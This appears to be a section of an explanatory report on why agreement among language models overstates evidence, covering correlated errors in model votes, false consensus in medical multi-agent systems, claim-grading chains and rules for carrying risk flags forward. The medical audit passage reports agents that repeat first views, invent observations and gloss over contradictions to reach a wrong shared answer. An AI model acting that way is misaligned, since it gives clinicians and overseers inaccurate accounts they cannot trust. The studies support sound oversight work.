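*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared nine models' judgments with the majority view of 100 people on each of 1,000 items. The models' majority vote matched the human majority 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. Independent models with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they matched the human majority only 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% under independence. Some of the mismatches may be defensible readings, since the test deliberately included items on which people disagreed.

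Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the three leading models were right 91% to 93% of the time but made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Using models from different companies didn't help much, because the average correlation between errors was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. The errors of leading models and small open ones were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, so a mixed group of eleven was worth 3.8 independent models. But adding weaker models to gain independence is of limited use, because the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models.

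The last row of the table is the closest to the library example, but it may overstate the problem. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) appears to measure agreement among all the answers, not only the wrong ones, and models also agree when they are all right.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so voting often discarded a right answer. The comparison somewhat favours the single model because the researchers identified it after seeing the results.

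There is also a theoretical limit. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) considers models that are each right with probability $\alpha$ and whose errors depend partly on a common hidden factor. With a correlation of $\rho$ between the underlying variables that produce the errors, the error rate of even an unlimited number of models approaches

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1 - \alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

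where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each model is right 80% of the time and $\rho$ is 0.5, about 12% of the combined answers remain wrong.

The provenance field should record which model wrote each claim, but the coordinator can't tell from model names how often two models make the same mistake. For that, it needs past claims with known outcomes. If 91% of the claims on which two components agreed turned out to be true, the coordinator can assign a probability of 0.91 to a new claim they agree on, even if the formula for independent errors gives a different number. Running the published attack on the test copy would usually add more evidence than a third model's opinion, because the result doesn't depend on what the models learned in training.

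### False agreement among medical agents

In the studies of voting, models answer separately. When agents discuss a case first, they can also copy each other's mistakes. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined this in six systems whose AI agents play medical specialists, discuss a case and agree on an answer. The study ran the systems on six sets of medical questions, some with images, for 14,400 cases in total. The systems did better than a single model in some settings, but often did worse when the single model was already strong.

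The researchers read 720 logs and identified ten recurring failures. Two clinicians then checked these categories on another 360 logs. An automated auditor looked for each failure while the systems worked, without changing what they did.

| Failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Agents repeated their first views instead of rechecking the case | 98.4% |
| An agent failed to use the specialist knowledge its role required | 42.7% |
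| The final answer relied on an agent's role instead of the evidence | 28.8% |
| An agent introduced an unsupported observation | 16.6% |
| A conflict remained unresolved during discussion | 9.3% |
| The final answer ignored a contradiction between the agents' reasons | 5.5% |
| A wrong majority overrode a correct minority | 5.1% |

Some failures can occur only in systems that include the relevant step, so the percentages are based on different sets of cases. The last percentage also understates the risk that a correct minority will be overridden, because many cases had no correct minority.

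In one pathology case, an agent chose the right answer but mistook a specimen label for a surgical clamp. The other agents built on that description, and they all eventually agreed on a wrong answer. In another case, three specialists chose the same answer using incompatible rules for staging cancer, and the coordinating agent dismissed the conflict as a difference in terminology. A coordinator that compares only recommendations can make the same mistake with the library. If one component advises against the upgrade because of the tax function and another because of the price flaw, they agree on what to do, but neither has confirmed the other's claim.

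When systems combined the views, they relied on an agent's role in 35% of first attempts and 69% of third attempts. Extra rounds may not cause this increase, because not every system or case reached a third round. The percentages are also approximate, because the auditor made errors. Medical experts rejected 48 of a sample of 200 findings, and they found 6 failures among 200 cases that the auditor had cleared. All the percentages come from exam-style questions, not from the treatment of patients.

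Zhu and colleagues recommend showing clinicians the votes, the dissenting reasons and the unresolved contradictions along with the answer. Similarly, a coordinator should collect each component's claims and evidence before the components see each other's, and keep those first reports unchanged.

### Grading every step in a chain

Raja proposes judging a claim by the track record of everything that passed it on. He adapts a method that Islamic scholars developed to assess sayings attributed to the Prophet Muhammad, which reached them through chains of narrators. In his system, the "narrators" are sources, programs, models and people. Each has a grade for each subject, from reliable to rejected, and a model's grade lapses when its version changes.

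A chain gets the grade of its weakest narrator, and a chain with a missing step can't rank above "weak". Agreement from a second chain can raise the grade if the two chains share no narrator, model family or original source, and if at least one confirming chain is good enough on its own. The system separately checks whether the claim contradicts what it already holds. The grade and the result of this check determine whether the system uses the claim, sends it to a person or quarantines it.

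The weakest-link rule resembles the upper limit for the five-claim chain. Under this rule, a strong final model can't make up for a bad source, but the grade doesn't fall when small risks add up over many fairly good steps. Raja acknowledges that a repeated lossy step should count against a chain and that his software doesn't yet do this.

He tested the system on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks after deliberately corrupting some of them. The software quarantined 4,057 claims, 29% of those in the evaluation, and all of them had passed through a rejected step. It therefore applied its rule correctly, but the rule may be inefficient. The rejected step was designed to corrupt only 15% of its claims, so most of the quarantined claims were probably intact.

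The grading process correctly identified three of four steps from audit results. It never graded the worst step, which corrupted 18% of its claims, because too few of them appeared in the audited sample. The confirmation rule worked in all 603 tested pairs from Wikipedia and all 104 from textbooks. Raja had set the weak grades in those tests himself, so the results don't show that confirmed claims are more often true.

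The system accepted no corrupted claims, but it accepted at most 4.8% of claims in the main comparison. Its check for contradictions relied on overlapping words and couldn't evaluate most real sentences. Raja therefore calls the comparison with a system that uses confidence scores inconclusive.

### Combining safety assertions

In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Xiaofei Zhao proposes rules for updating claims automatically as developers assemble a system. (This is not the Zhao whose audit rules appear earlier.) Zhao's Composable Assurance Framework attaches a machine-readable assertion to each data set, model or tool. An assertion has six fields: the property, a description, the measurement method, the value, the evidence and the conditions under which it holds.

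*Propagation* calculates a new assertion when a component changes. In one example, a company adds 2,000 documents with an accuracy of 0.80 to 8,000 with an accuracy of 0.95:

$$\frac{0.95 \times 8000 + 0.80 \times 2000}{10000} = 0.92$$

The figure for the merged collection is correct for a document picked at random from it, but if a customer's question concerns only the new documents, the relevant figure is still 0.80. Sometimes the coordinator has to replace a property with a different one when carrying it from an input to an output. Whether a data set contains personal details is a yes-or-no matter, but a model trained on data needs a measured score for how well it resists revealing what it memorised.

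*Aggregation* combines assertions about parallel components. For two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, the framework's cautious option is to take the lower score. This can overstate robustness if the combined system works only when both models are right, because the earlier inequality then allows any score from 0.4 to 0.6.

*Dependency* makes one assertion conditional on others. For example, a performance score counts only if the log shows that training finished properly. If a condition is missing or fails, any assertion that depends on it is invalid. This rule is the easiest to defend because it doesn't require converting different kinds of evidence into one number.

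The framework's only test is a worked example of a chatbot that answers questions from a document collection. The example shows how the rules would pass values along and trigger a return to an earlier version when the chatbot's error rate reaches 5%. It doesn't measure whether the combined values predict how a real system behaves.

### Carrying residuals and flags forward

Averaging suits some measurements, but not unresolved issues or risk flags. If three components raise no flag and one raises a high-severity payment flag, the average severity is low even though the danger to the shop hasn't changed. A better rule is to keep each unresolved issue and flag attached to every conclusion that depends on it until something resolves it. None of the studies above tests this rule, but it follows from what these fields are for.

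When the coordinator combines reports, it should keep every distinct unresolved issue. If several flags concern the same danger, it should keep the highest severity. It can merge two flags that came from the same notice, as long as it keeps both identifiers and any difference in the required response. What counts as a resolution depends on the issue or flag.

| Open item in the library report | What resolves it | What leaves it open |
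|---|---|---|
| The maintainers' notices were unavailable | A completed look-up | Another component's clean report from a different source |
| The firewall may not cover the mobile app | Running the attack through the mobile app | A rise in the average confidence of the reports |
| Two reports disagree about version 5.0.0 | Evidence that explains which one is wrong, or that they tested different things | A majority vote |
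| The payment flag requires a person's decision | A decision by someone with the authority to clear it | A low probability that an outsider could exploit the flaw |

When an item is resolved, the coordinator should add an entry to the record and keep the original. The entry should state who or what settled the question, the evidence used and the version it applies to. The version matters because a fix in 5.0.1 leaves the flag on 5.0.0 in place. The coordinator can then reopen the item if the evidence proves wrong.

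Residuals could pile up until nobody reads them. The company can limit this by letting a named person accept a small doubt for a particular decision. For instance, the engineer might accept the unresolved firewall question when upgrading a test copy with no real customers, but that doubt would still block the upgrade of the live shop.
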